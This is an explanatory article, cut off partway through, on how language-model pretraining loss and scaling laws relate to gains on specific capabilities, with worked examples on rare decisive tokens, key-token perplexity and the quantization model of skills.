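# How pretraining loss relates to gains on specific capabilities

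## What does pretraining loss measure?

Pretraining loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next token of a text during pretraining. A token is the unit the model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of a word. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it does this across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, so that the tokens that actually came next would get a higher probability. Developers track the loss during a training run and use it to decide how large the next model should be.

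Most people want a model to recall facts, do arithmetic, write working code or solve hard problems. None of these abilities is part of the definition of the loss, so researchers have had to find out by experiment how each one changes as the loss falls.

### From probabilities to one number

Take the sentence "Marie Curie discovered radium." and suppose that the tokenizer, the routine that cuts text into tokens, divides it into four words and a full stop. At each position the model has assigned some probability p to the token that really follows. The per-token loss is −ln p, minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is zero when the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. With invented but plausible probabilities, the sum looks like this:

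| Correct token | Probability p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Marie | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| Curie | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| discovered | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| radium | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The five losses add up to 11.33, so the mean is 2.27 nats per token (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). More than half of the total comes from the first word, which the model had to predict with no preceding context.

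This average, taken over a very large body of text, is called cross-entropy. It is the sum of the entropy of the text and the extra loss caused by differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Training can reduce only the extra loss, because entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even for a predictor that knew the true probability of every continuation.

Loss is commonly converted to perplexity or bits per byte. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the mean loss, here e^2.27, or about 9.6. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 9.6 equally likely tokens. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. Here the total loss is 11.33 nats, which is 16.35 bits after dividing by ln 2, and the sentence is 30 bytes long, so the result is 0.545 bits per byte.

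The second conversion matters because tokenizers differ. Suppose another model splits "discovered" and "radium" into two pieces each but gives the whole sentence the same probability. The total is still 11.33 nats, but there are now seven tokens, so the loss drops to 1.62 nats per token and the perplexity to 5.0. The second model looks much better, although its predictions are no better and its bits per byte are the same. For the same reason, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) warned in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that some constants in their fitted formulas depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and have no fundamental meaning.

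Bits per byte doesn't correct for the fact that some text is easier to predict. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on the parts of the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. Chinchilla scored 0.337 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub and 1.111 on a set of generated mathematics problems. The ranking of two models can also depend on the text. Jurassic-1, a model of about 178 billion parameters, predicted the mathematics problems better than Chinchilla (1.037 against 1.111) but predicted old books from Project Gutenberg much worse (0.890 against 0.548). A loss figure therefore means little unless we know which text it was measured on. Trends carry over between texts better than levels do. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on kinds of text other than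 the training data, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in step with the loss on text like the training data.

### Training loss and validation loss

Training loss is computed on the text the model is currently training on. Validation loss is the same average computed on text that the developers held out. In pretraining the two are nearly equal if the model sees each text only once, whereas in many other areas of machine learning training loss understates the loss on unseen text. The model predicts each batch before its parameters are updated on that batch, so if every batch is new, training loss is measured on unseen text. Hoffmann and colleagues relied on this when they fitted their formula to smoothed training loss, which they describe as an unbiased estimate of the test loss as long as the run uses fewer tokens than the whole dataset contains.

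Training loss stops matching held-out loss when the training data is repeated. On a second pass, the model has already trained on those exact sentences, so part of the fall in training loss comes from memorizing them, which doesn't lower the loss on held-out text. The resulting gap is usually called overfitting, and it grows when a large model trains on little data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the overfitting penalty depended on the ratio N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the dataset. A model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much data to avoid the penalty. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) accounts for overfitting by adding a term to the loss formula that rises with model size and falls with the amount of data.

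Real training runs often repeat some sources and use only part of others. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included 3.4 passes over Wikipedia, 1.24 passes over its main web collection and only about an eighth of its GitHub code. Validation text can also end up in the training data. On WikiText-103, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla reached a perplexity of 7.16, compared with 7.75 for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, advised caution about this comparison because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, which made its training data more likely to include the test articles.

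### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of model size, amount of data or computation. Kaplan and colleagues made the idea central to language modelling. They trained Transformers, the standard network design, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions), and found that the loss followed power laws. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95 as long as data was plentiful. They also concluded that as the available computation C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. Developers accordingly built very large models and trained many of them, including GPT-3 and Gopher, on about 300 billion tokens.

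Hoffmann and colleagues reached different advice two years later. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens; the other five quantities are constants to estimate. E is the irreducible loss, the level an ideal predictor would reach, which in principle equals the entropy of the text. A/N^a is the extra loss that even the best possible network with N parameters would have. B/D^b is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. Both exponents are estimated at about a third, so returns diminish quickly. With an exponent of 0.35, halving A/N^a takes about seven times as many parameters.

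The best split of a budget follows in a few lines. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the step that computes the parameter changes costs about twice as much again. Hence C ≈ 6ND. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves a function of N alone:

L = E + A/N^a + B × (6N/C)^b

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

a × A/N^a = b × B × (6N/C)^b

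and solving for N gives the compute-optimal size:

N_opt = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)) × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

Model size therefore grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and data as C^(a/(a+b)), where C is the compute budget. The two reducible terms stay in a fixed proportion as C grows, so the loss above E shrinks as C^(−ab/(a+b)).

If a and b are equal, parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Equal growth was the main conclusion of Hoffmann and colleagues, who estimated the exponent for model size by three methods and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They tested it by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on nearly every test.

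But the published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
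| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The paper's constants were wrong for two reasons. It had rounded b to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. More seriously, the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, because the original team had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The faulty constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used.

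With the corrected constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla (N = 70 billion, D = 1.4 trillion) is

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739 nats per token.

For Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) the same sum is 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 1.9996. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers its loss by 0.03 nats, but its smaller dataset raises it by nearly 0.06. For Chinchilla's budget of about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, the formula gives an optimal model of 73 billion parameters trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to what the team built. Ten times that budget, optimally allocated, would lower the loss by only about 0.05 nats, since E already makes up over nine tenths of the loss.

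The irreducible loss, E, is extrapolated from a fitted curve that flattens towards it far beyond any model in the data, so small changes in the fit change the estimate. The original constants give Chinchilla a loss of 1.921, within 3 per cent of the corrected figure, but 0.227 nats of that is above E, compared with 0.157 under the corrected constants. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixed the exponents in advance, refitted the Chinchilla runs and obtained an E between 1.76 and 1.79, with an optimum of about 36 tokens per parameter. Any claim about how close a model has come to perfect prediction is therefore uncertain, and applies only to one text collection and one tokenizer.

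Later work has largely explained why the 2020 and 2022 results differ. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, noted that the 2020 team had left vocabulary parameters out of its counts, which matters a good deal in small models. They used the Hoffmann formula to simulate models of the sizes used in 2020, counted parameters the 2020 way, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 instead of 0.50. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, investigated the difference with real training runs. They first reproduced the 2020 result as it stood before the 2020 team adjusted it, with an exponent of about 0.85. Including the final layer's compute lowered the exponent to 0.70, and shortening the warm-up phase of training, which had been too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the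 optimizer for each model size brought it to about 0.50.

The advice to scale parameters and data together has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by as much as 15.2 per cent, but that this hardly changed the constants or the ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it is cheaper to run.

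Extrapolation is much less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training budget in each set, these fits disagreed by factors of 14 to 146 about the computation needed to reach a given loss. Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting and part from real ambiguity in the data. The form of the equation is also open to question. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports evidence that model size and data interact, whereas the Hoffmann formula adds their effects. Finally, the law describes well-tuned models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small models with many combinations of settings such as the learning rate.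 They needed to try 256 combinations at each size to find an accurate scaling law, and could see none when they used the best of 4.

### How a task is scored

A downstream task tests a trained model on a particular ability, such as answering trivia or solving word problems. Evaluators can score the model's output in several ways.

Under exact match, the model writes an answer, which the evaluator counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. For mathematics, the evaluator often compares only the final number, and for code, it runs the program against tests. If the model gets several attempts, the score can be pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

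In a common form of multiple-choice test, the evaluator takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's answer. Random guessing among four options scores 25 per cent on average.

The evaluator can also compute the loss on the reference answer instead of scoring the model's answer as right or wrong. This is the same −ln p as in pretraining, computed only on the tokens of the correct answer.

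The choice of metric can decide whether a model seems to have improved. For a question whose answer is "radium", an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) might give "radium" a probability of 0.01 and a later one 0.20, while both give the wrong answer "uranium" 0.50. The loss on the reference answer falls from 4.61 to 1.61. Exact match on the most probable answer shows no change, since both checkpoints answer "uranium". If the question is multiple choice with the options radium, helium, iron and neon, and helium is the most probable wrong option at 0.05 for both checkpoints, the result changes from wrong to right. Anyone forecasting benchmark scores from the loss also has to account for how the metric turns probabilities into scores.

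The scaling law's five constants are fitted to losses averaged over all tokens in the training mix, not to scores on any task, and two models with quite different strengths could have the same average loss. Gopher and Chinchilla illustrate how unevenly task scores can change when the difference in loss is small. The corrected formula puts the two models 0.026 nats, or 1.3 per cent, apart. Hoffmann and colleagues report that average accuracy on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, rose from 60.0 per cent for Gopher to 67.6 for Chinchilla. Accuracy on RACE-h, a reading comprehension test, rose from 71.6 to 82.3, but both models scored 81.8 on PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense. Chinchilla did worse in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, although its loss was lower on every part of the Pile. Some of those subjects have only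 a hundred or so questions, so a small fall may be chance. Chinchilla also had a different optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of training text, and the formula's 0.026 nats doesn't include the effects of those changes.

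## How can a large gain on a few hard examples barely move the average?

Pretraining loss gives every token the same weight, though most tokens have little effect on whether an answer is right. If the loss falls by d nats on a fraction f of the tokens and doesn't change on the rest, the average falls by f × d. When f is tiny, the average barely changes even if d is very large.

### A worked example

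Suppose that 0.1 per cent of tokens are decisive steps in hard problems, such as choosing the right substitution in an integral. During training, the loss on these tokens falls from 3.0 to 0.5 nats, so the model's probability for the right token rises from e^−3.0, or 5 per cent, to e^−0.5, or 61 per cent. This lowers the average loss over all tokens by 0.001 × 2.5 = 0.0025 nats.

If a problem's solution has four decisive steps and the model gets everything in between right, its chance of producing the solution is the product of the four steps' probabilities, each given the steps before it. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding losses, so this chance is e^−L, where L is the total loss on the four steps. As L falls from 12 to 2, the chance rises from about 6 in a million to 13.5 per cent.

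A gain of 0.005 nats on half of all tokens lowers the average by exactly as much:

| | Gain on 0.1% of tokens | Gain on half of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss on each improved token | 2.5 nats | 0.005 nats |
| Fall in the average | 0.0025 nats | 0.0025 nats |
| Probability of an improved token | 5% to 61% | for example, 50% to 50.25% |
| Chance of the four-step solution | 6 in a million to 13.5% | at most 6.1 to 6.3 in a million |

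The last entry assumes that all four decisive steps happen to be in the improved half. Nobody using the model would notice the difference.

The scoring method affects how visible the first kind of gain is. With five attempts per problem, pass@5 rises from 0.003 per cent to 52 per cent. A model that always writes its most probable token would go from always failing to always succeeding, provided that some wrong token was more probable than the right one when the right one had a probability of 5 per cent. In real problems, a wrong token is also less likely to ruin the answer than in the example, because many problems can be solved in several ways and a model can sometimes notice and correct a wrong step.

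Small gains spread over many tokens matter when an answer is long and all of it has to be right. The newsletter Interconnects compares text generation to chip manufacturing, which takes hundreds or thousands of successive steps. At 99.9 per cent reliability per step, a 1,000-step process succeeds 36.8 per cent of the time; at 99.99 per cent, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. That improvement would lower the loss from 0.0010 to 0.0001 nats per token, so the average would drop by only 0.0009 nats even if every token improved by that much. The calculation assumes that all steps are equally risky. One reader replied that the errors might instead cluster in the few steps that need an ability the model lacks, which would again be a case of a small f and a large d.

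### How small is 0.0025 nats?

The scaling law gives one way to judge the size of a 0.0025-nat reduction in average loss, by the extra computation it takes. Under the corrected Hoffmann constants, Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 nats above the irreducible level, and with the best split between parameters and data this excess shrinks as C^−0.178, where C is computation. Reducing the excess to 0.1545 takes (0.157/0.1545)^(1/0.178) ≈ 1.09 times the computation. Starting from a hundred times Chinchilla's computation, the same reduction would take about 23 per cent more. The extra computation would improve the model generally, but not necessarily on the decisive steps.

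Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by roughly 0.02 nats between training runs with different random seeds, though their models were far smaller than Chinchilla. That is eight times the 0.0025-nat fall in the example. If 0.02 is the standard deviation, it would take about 500 runs of each kind to establish the fall with reasonable confidence. On the decisive tokens alone, the difference would be 2.5 nats, and a few runs would probably be enough.

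An error's effect on the average loss can be arbitrarily small. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a Transformer that must copy a string of zeros and ones. If the model copies some string with certainty at every length, then at every sufficiently large length there is another string that it copies wrongly, and the average loss on these failures approaches zero as the strings grow.

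Their experiments used a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings get longer, the model's outputs for the two become nearly identical, so it ends both copies with a 0. The loss on that wrong last token is large but bounded, because the proof assumes that the computer never rounds a probability down to zero. Averaging divides this loss by the length of the string, so its contribution shrinks toward zero as the string grows. The gradient, which training uses to correct the parameters, also shrinks toward zero. The proof covers Transformers with the common ways of encoding position. A small model trained for the task behaved as predicted, and Google's open model Gemma 3 4B did too, with more noise.

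Veličković and colleagues also point out that loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy, so it can rise while accuracy improves. For example, a model that answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and always gives its answer a probability of 80 per cent, has an average loss of 0.50 nats. A model that answers 85 per cent correctly, but always gives its answer a probability of 99 per cent, has a higher average loss of 0.70 nats, because each wrong answer has a loss of 4.6 nats.

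### Which tokens improve during training?

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) followed individual tokens through training. The study used checkpoints from six models in the open OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. For each token in a sample of validation text, it fitted a straight line to the token's perplexity across checkpoints and classed the token as falling, rising or stagnated. A token counted as stagnated if its perplexity had no significant trend and the first and last values were within 5 per cent of the average. About 40 per cent of tokens fluctuated too much to fit any class.

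As training went on, perplexity stagnated on more tokens and kept falling on fewer. The stagnated tokens were mostly prepositions, determiners such as "the", and punctuation. Tokens that had stagnated in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after a tenth of its training had also stagnated in the larger models, whereas many that had stagnated in the largest model were still improving in the smaller ones. The 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse on some tokens, and in larger models perplexity on those tokens first rose and then fell. The smooth average curve is the net result of all these changes, so it doesn't show whether individual gains arrive gradually or suddenly.

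A model's loss on the text of a test can fall without its accuracy improving. Xia and colleagues tested the same checkpoints on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, giving the models two solved examples before each question. On 12 tasks where accuracy rose steadily with scale, the perplexity of the right and wrong options fell together for most of training and diverged only near the end. Getting better at predicting both kinds of option doesn't help a model choose between them. On six tasks with abrupt gains, accuracy rose steeply once validation perplexity dropped below 8, a loss of 2.08 nats. In the two largest models, the perplexity gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point.

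In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) made a similar count for mathematics. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and measured its loss on about 320,000 validation tokens after every billion training tokens.

| Course of the token's loss | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| High, then low | 26% |
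| Low, then high | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens showed a notable fall. The team suspected that the persistently hard ones were mostly unpredictable by nature.

They then tried training only on the tokens that seemed worth learning. They trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics. For each token in the web pages, they subtracted the reference model's loss from the loss of the model being trained. A large difference means that the model predicts the token badly but could learn to predict it. They computed the training loss only on the 60 per cent of tokens with the largest difference (70 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model), but still fed in the full text as context.

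The smaller model's average accuracy on nine mathematics tests rose to 38.1 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for the same model trained on every token. For the larger model, the figures were 66.2 and 55.8 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 6.4 to 29.8 per cent.

The reference model behind these gains of 16.5 and 10.4 points had learned from curated problems and synthetic ones written by GPT models, so its choice of tokens carried information about what would score well on the tests. The gains therefore don't measure how much ordinary training goes to useless tokens. Without the high-quality reference data, Lin and colleagues found an average improvement of at most 3.3 per cent. Still, the experiment shows that a model's mathematics scores can depend heavily on which tokens it improves on, even when it reads the same text.

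### Loss gaps confined to a few tokens

Two finished models can also differ mainly on a small group of tokens. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared Transformers with gated convolutions, which need less compute. A Transformer's attention can look up any earlier token by its content, whereas a convolution combines earlier tokens with fixed filters. The team trained both kinds of model on the Pile and divided more than 10 million validation tokens into two groups. One group contained tokens that completed a pair that had already appeared in the same passage but had appeared at most 1,250 times in training. In a text about Tim Rice, for example, "Rice" belongs to this group from the second time it follows "Tim". These tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted, on average, for 82 per cent of the loss gap between gated convolutions and attention.

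Their results give a measured example of f × d. On these repeated pairs, a Transformer with 125 million parameters had a loss of 0.77 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 46 per cent for the right token. Hyena, a gated convolution with 158 million parameters, had a loss of 1.61 nats, or 20 per cent. Multiplying the difference of 0.84 nats by the pairs' share of tokens, 0.064, gives 0.054, which accounts for all of the overall gap of about 0.05. Hyena was very slightly better on the other 93.6 per cent of tokens. Even a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters predicted the repeated pairs worse than a Transformer a twentieth of its size.

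Arora and colleagues also closed 97.4 per cent of the gap by adding a limited, input-dependent form of attention to convolution models, so the missing ability to look things up was very likely its cause. Their rule for finding recall tokens catches only exact repeats, so it groups any recall that depends on a synonym or a paraphrase with the other tokens.

The imbalance is even greater in long documents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity predicts task performance well for short texts but much less well for long ones. In an experiment in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), Llama 2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for far longer inputs.

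*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced this to the small number of tokens that depend on distant text. In one retrieval test, the model must find a number in a long list and report it in a sentence. The model can predict most of the sentence from the wording of the question and needs the list only for the number. Accuracy was closely related to perplexity on the number and almost unrelated to perplexity on the other words.

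Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so the team devised a way to find the equivalent tokens. A reference model predicts each token twice, once with the whole preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it. A key token has to meet two conditions:

- The full text raises its log probability by more than 2 nats, which multiplies the probability by at least 7.4.
- With the full text, its probability exceeds e^−2, or 13.5 per cent. This excludes tokens that remain hard to predict in any case.

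The two conditions identified the answers in the retrieval test with 98.2 per cent accuracy. In a collection of long government reports, fewer than 10 per cent of tokens met even the first condition. Fang and colleagues then computed perplexity on the key tokens of 50 reports for a range of models and compared it with the models' scores on three long-text benchmarks. A useful measure should have a correlation near −1, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

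| Benchmark | Correlation with ordinary perplexity | Correlation with key-token perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

Giving such tokens up to five times the normal weight in further training also helped. In the best setting, LongEval accuracy reached 46 per cent, compared with 24 per cent under equal weights, but the LongBench score rose only from 26.9 to 28.2. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, likewise suspect that equal weighting during pretraining is one reason models struggle with long texts.

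Distant text can also help many of the other tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that over 40 per cent of tokens became easier to predict when the available context doubled, in almost all settings. The two results are compatible if many tokens gain a little and a few gain a lot. The average loss combines both kinds of gain, so we can't tell from the average alone how much each contributed.

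In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers in which half the layers could attend to only a window of 128 tokens. They removed the position encoding, the numbers that mark each token's position, from the other layers. Validation loss hardly changed, and neither did the average over 19 short-text tests (38.0 before and 37.9 after, for a model with 0.22 billion parameters). Yet that model's score on finding items hidden in long inputs rose from 49.6 to 67.8, and the score of a model with 0.66 billion parameters rose from 65.9 to 82.3. The validation text came from a general web collection, in which few tokens are likely to need distant context, so f may have been close to zero. In that case, even a large improvement in retrieval could have had almost no effect on the loss.

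In a second study, *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to key-token loss alone. Like the Hoffmann law, it is a sum of terms, here with separate ones for model size, training on short texts and training on long texts. It fitted 109 training configurations well, and when its constants were fitted to smaller models, it predicted the key-token loss of larger ones with an average error below 2 per cent. Loss on a rare kind of token can thus be as regular as the overall average. The law can't hold indefinitely, though, because its fitted floor is negative and loss can't fall below zero.

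Finding the tokens that matter for an ability is harder than averaging over them. The number selected depends on the reference model, the documents and the thresholds. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) used a different reference model and selected 3,920 key tokens from 49 reports of up to 32,768 tokens, or 80 per report. The tokens that matter for one ability may not matter for another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied the key-token method to short written-out solutions, where nothing depends on distant text. Key-token perplexity had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with how well the different styles of solution worked, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. This work has no comparable automatic test for the decisive steps of a proof or a program, so the 0.1 per cent in the worked example remains an assumption.

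### Do the last fractions of a bit demand the most understanding?

Gwern Branwen used the same kind of arithmetic in *The Scaling Hypothesis* to argue that the last fractions of a bit separating a model from human performance require the most understanding. A model in training first learns letter frequencies, then words, then grammar. These regularities occur everywhere, so the loss falls quickly. After that, the model can improve only on tokens that depend on something harder, such as keeping a story consistent, working out what caused an event or following an argument. Such tokens are few, so each new ability lowers the average loss by only a small fraction of a bit. On this view, a model that matched human performance, which Gwern put at about 0.7 bits per character, would have to reason about as well as people do.

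Xia and colleagues found some evidence for this order of learning. They combined the predictions of a small and a large OPT model to generate text to which the small model gave a higher probability than the large one did. The results were grammatical but made little sense. In one, the narrator wakes her husband and finds that she is still asleep. Models of all sizes first learned to give such passages a higher probability. With more training, the larger models began to give them a lower one, but the smallest never did.

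The human baseline of 0.7 bits per character is much less certain. Claude Shannon's guessing experiments put the information in English text at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, and later estimates range from about 0.8 to over 2. Some of the later estimates came from statistical models of text, not from people. When asked about the 0.7 figure, Gwern said it was a judgement. He rounded the estimates down because the experiments used narrow genres and gave people little training, and he would not have been surprised by 0.6. His reasons are sensible, but his adjustment is as large as the gap he was trying to measure.

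Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla reached 0.667 bits per byte on the general web pages in the Pile, and in English a byte is nearly the same as a character. If 0.7 bits per character were the human level on such text, Chinchilla had passed it in 2022 while still getting many college mathematics questions wrong. The comparison is rough because Shannon used different texts. But even equal averages would not imply equal understanding, because a model can know word frequencies and stock phrases better than any person does. In the worked example, an advantage of 0.005 nats on half of all tokens would exactly offset a deficit of 2.5 nats on the decisive steps.

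Another doubt is that much of what a larger model gains may be rare facts, which it may store without reasoning any better. The essay *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes scaling laws to ever rarer features in the data. Such a feature could as easily be the name of a minor footballer as a pattern of inference. Xia and colleagues also generated text to which the large model gave a higher probability than the small one did. They print two samples, one naming a football player at Iowa and the other describing a report by the United Nations climate panel. Both fit the suspicion about rare facts, though two samples are too few to prove much.

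Decisive steps could easily make up a very small part of the remaining reducible loss. At 3.0 nats on 0.1 per cent of tokens, they contribute 0.003 nats to the average, about 2 per cent of Chinchilla's 0.157 nats above the irreducible level. A model could remove the other 98 per cent and still solve the four-step problem only 6 times in a million. A scaling law also can't show whether the steps are learnable. The standard error of the irreducible loss is 0.03 nats, ten times their contribution, so a fit could include their loss in the irreducible term without visibly changing the curve.

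Gwern's argument is strongest for a model that has completely closed the gap with human text. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* relates a model's extra loss above the entropy of human text to the time an ideal judge needs to tell the model from a human. Suppose a model matched human text perfectly except on the decisive steps, one token in a thousand, where its loss stayed at 3.0 nats even though the right step was fully determined. Its extra loss would average 0.003 nats per token. The judge would need to read about 770 tokens on average to reach ten-to-one odds (ln 10 divided by 0.003), yet the model would still fail almost every hard problem.

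## Is a smooth loss curve made of many sudden steps?

If a rare skill can improve sharply without visibly changing the average loss, many skills could do so at different times while the average still falls smoothly. Researchers call a rapid fall in loss on a group of related examples during training a breakthrough. If training consists mostly of breakthroughs, a smooth loss curve can't be used to predict when a particular ability will appear.

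### Adding up S-shaped curves

Suppose that a model has five skills to learn and that each is needed for a fifth of the tokens. The loss on a skill's tokens starts at 1 nat and follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + (t/T)^8), where t is the training step and T is the step at which half the loss has gone. The fall is quick. While t merely doubles, from 0.71T to 1.41T, the loss drops from 0.94 to 0.06. Let T be 1,000 steps for the first skill and twice as long for each of the following ones:

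| Step | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 8,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 16,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The average falls by 0.2 with every doubling of training time. Plotted against the logarithm of the training step, it stays within about 0.015 of a straight line, and that deviation would disappear with more skills at closer intervals. But five gradual curves could have the same average.

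### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this idea to explain why loss follows a power law. They assumed that what a model learns comes in indivisible units, which they called quanta. A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm or any other basic skill, and a model either has it or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently used skills first, because those lower the average most. The frequencies follow a power law, so the k-th most common skill helps to predict a share of tokens equal to

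p_k = k^−(1+α)/Z

where α is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that each token needs exactly one skill, and that learning the skill lowers the loss on its tokens by g nats. A model with the first n skills then has the average loss

L_n = F + g × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

where F is the loss of a model that has every skill. Replacing the sum with an integral from n to infinity gives

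L_n ≈ F + g/(αZ) × n^−α

so the loss above F is a power law in the number of skills. With α = 0.35, the thousandth skill lowers the average by only about 1/11,000 as much as the first, although the gain on its own tokens is just as large.

To relate loss to model size, Michaud and colleagues assumed that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. Then n is proportional to N, and the loss above F shrinks as N^−α. For data, they assumed that a model needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. The rarest skill it can learn from D training examples is the one for which D × p_n equals that number, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and the loss above F shrinks as D^(−α/(1+α)). They derived the same exponent for training steps by assuming that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

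The exponent for data should therefore be smaller than the one for parameters, but the published scaling laws don't show this. In the corrected Hoffmann formula, the parameter exponent is 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.348/1.348, or 0.258. The fitted value is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. The original, faulty constants were closer to the theory, with a data exponent of 0.285 against a prediction of 0.253. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the quantization model can predict the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. It proposes a "domino" model in which the two exponents are equal, as they would be if each new skill took about as long to learn as the last, however rare it was. The paper acknowledges that the domino model doesn't fully describe real scaling either.

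### Data built out of separate skills

Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on a dataset built to satisfy their assumptions. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. Part of the string indicates which of 500 subtasks applies, and the network must work out whether the number of ones in three particular positions, out of 100, is odd or even. Knowing only two of the three positions doesn't help, so learning half of a subtask doesn't reduce the loss. The most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

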